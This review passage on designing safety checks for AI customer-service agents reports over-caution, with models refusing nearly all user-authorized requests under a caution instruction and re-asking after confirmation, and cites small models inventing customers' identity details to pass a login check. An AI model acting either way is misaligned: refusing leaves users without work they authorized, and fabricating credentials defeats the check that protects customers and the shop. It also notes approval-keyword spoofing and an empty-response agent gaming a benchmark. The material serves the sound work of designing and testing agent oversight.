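An agent may not find a good action after a bad one is blocked. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) tested two small models on simulated airline and retail tasks. The checks blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly without breaking a rule. After a block, they recovered at most 21% of the time. In many of the tasks completed by breaking a rule, the model had invented a customer's identity details to get past a login check.

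*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and notes that this finding comes from only one of them. *OSGuard* (2026) reports a similar result with stronger models. When Gemini 3 Pro checked Claude Sonnet 4.5's actions on a computer, the share of tasks completed safely stayed at 62.2%, and the share completed unsafely fell only from 37.8% to 33.3%. Gemini turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that would have succeeded.

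### People who approve actions

People stop reading approval requests carefully if they get too many, as Anthropic has found with its own users. There is little direct evidence of how quickly this happens or how many errors people miss as a result. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a similar concern from older research on automation. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge argued that people who no longer do a job themselves lose the skill and attention they need to catch a machine's mistakes.

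Approval requests can easily become too numerous to manage. Waghmare and Sufi's gate would have required approval 1,904 times in 1,209 ordinary runs. Suppose a reviewer who gets 200 requests a day catches half of the bad actions, but would catch 90% if there were only 20 requests. If the 20 riskiest requests include 80% of the bad actions, reviewing only those would catch 72% of the total, as long as the company could identify them.

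Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian say a request for approval should name the specific action, the key details and the consequences, so that the user approves something concrete. "Allow the agent to continue?" gives the user nothing to check. A useful request might read: "Refund $640 to the Visa card that paid for order 841. The warehouse received the return today, but nobody has inspected it. We can't recall the money once it is sent." The user can see which premise is unchecked and can ask the warehouse to inspect the item first.

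The software then has to decide whether the reply amounts to approval. Looking for words such as "yes" or "confirm" is unreliable, since a user may approve by writing "go ahead and delete it, as we discussed", and an attacker can easily include the right word. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian used a separate model, which was given the conversation but not the agent's reasoning, to judge whether the user had approved this particular action. If the amount or the recipient changes afterwards, the agent needs a new approval.

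### Informed abstention and over-caution

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that agents should pause more often, but not simply refuse. In what they call informed abstention, the agent holds back only the next action, says what is missing and tries to fill the gap. If it has to hand the matter to a person, it explains what it has tried. It also records the pause, so that a company can tell a sensible stop from a crash.

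The main objection is that cautious agents can become useless. A company notices every needless question immediately, but a mistaken action may not cause trouble until months later, so the company will be tempted to remove the checks. Good evidence also supports the objection. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 120 requests that an agent should not carry out yet and 24 that the user had clearly authorized. The table shows how often the agents carried out the authorized requests.

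| Model | No policy | Written instruction to be careful | Checks in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 4.2% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.8% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.7% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.2% | 8.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.8% | 62.5% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.2% | 66.7% | 83.3% |

A mild instruction to avoid guessing and to make sure the user wanted to proceed made GPT-4o refuse almost everything, even after the user had confirmed. With checks in software, six of the seven models did more of the authorized work than they had with no policy. They also stopped between 87.5% and 90.8% of the premature actions, compared with 50.8% to 80.0% without a policy. In most of the remaining cases, the agent declined without trying to use a tool, which did no harm but left no record.

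The comparison somewhat favours the software checks, because agents that had them also received an extra instruction not to ask again once the user had confirmed. GPT-4o and the Claude models seemed to make the mistake of asking again, so some of the improvement may come from that instruction. There were also only 24 authorized requests, so each one changes the score by about four percentage points.

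### Testing a policy

A company should test its policy on pairs of similar cases, like those in *AgentAbstain*, in which the agent should hold back in the first case and act in the second. For a refund, the pair might be the same order before and after the return reaches the warehouse. The customer's message should be identical in both cases, so that the agent can't tell them apart by the wording.

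The easiest way to make pairs is to start with a trap and add whatever is missing, such as the customer's confirmation. The company should report four measures together, because a bad policy can score well on any one of them.

| Measure | What to count | A bad policy that does well on it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Traps that end in a harmful action | Refuse everything |
| Safe actions blocked | Twins in which the agent fails to act | Approve everything |
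| Checking cost | Money, computation and questions to people per task | Never check |
| Delay | The typical time and the slowest 1% of tasks | Act before checks finish |

Ordinary benchmarks often miss these differences. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite research showing that graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that declines and to one that leaks a user's credit card number. They also cite a finding that an agent giving only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, a widely used customer service test, higher than GPT-4o.

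Half of the cases in a paired test are traps, so the results must be adjusted to predict everyday performance. Suppose policy A causes harm in 1% of traps and blocks 20% of their safe twins, policy B causes harm in 3% and blocks 5%, and 20 in 1,000 real requests are traps. If each harmful action costs $500 and each blocked safe action costs $5, A costs $1,080 per 1,000 requests and B costs $545. If each harmful action costs $5,000, A costs $1,980 and B costs $3,245. A company can't tell from a single combined score which policy suits it.

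The number of traps also limits what a good result can show. If an agent causes no harm in 100 independent traps, its true rate of harm could still be as high as 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 traps with no harm. The test should include traps that nobody used while designing the policy, because AMV-Guard missed more premises when the tools were unfamiliar.

### A policy for a support agent

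Suppose a customer writes to a shop that they have returned a pair of shoes from order 841 and asks for an $84 refund. The shop's AI agent has to look up the order, draft a reply, issue the refund and email the customer. The shop lets it issue refunds of up to $500 without approval.

| Step | Decision | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Check first | Software, using the customer's login | A model may invent details to get past an identity check |
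| Look up the order | Proceed | Model | Reading changes nothing, and software shows it only this customer's orders |
| Choose the item, if the order has two pairs of shoes | Ask which pair, naming both | Model | Only the customer knows which pair they mean |
| Draft the reply | Proceed while the refund checks run | Model | The agent can discard the draft, and nobody outside has seen it |
| Refund $500 or less | Check first, then pay if every condition holds | Software | The company may not get the money back |
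| Refund more than $500 | Check first, then ask for approval | Staff member | The possible loss justifies the time |
| Email the customer | Wait for confirmation of the payment, then send | Software | Nobody can unsend it, and the customer may rely on it |

The $500 limit comes from comparing the cost of a review with the loss it prevents. Suppose 0.5% of refunds are still wrong after the software checks, and a staff member catches 90% of those at $3 per review. Reviewing an $84 refund would prevent an average loss of 38 cents. Reviews start to pay for themselves at about $670, but the company sets the limit lower because dishonest claims may be more common among expensive items.

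Before paying a refund, the software confirms that the warehouse has received the shoes, the return was within the time limit and the amount is no more than the customer paid. The database command that checks these conditions also marks the refund "in progress", and fails if a colleague has already started the refund.

If the shoes have not arrived, the agent drops the draft and tells the customer that the refund will follow once they do. If the warehouse system is down, the agent cannot check whether they have arrived, so it tries once more and then passes the case to a named staff member. In the meantime, it can tell the customer that the shop has received the request, because that has been verified.

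If the payment service doesn't reply, the software checks the payment's status and retries only with the original idempotency key. It holds the email until the service replies. If the service still hasn't replied after an hour, the software alerts the staff member, who can phone the payment company.
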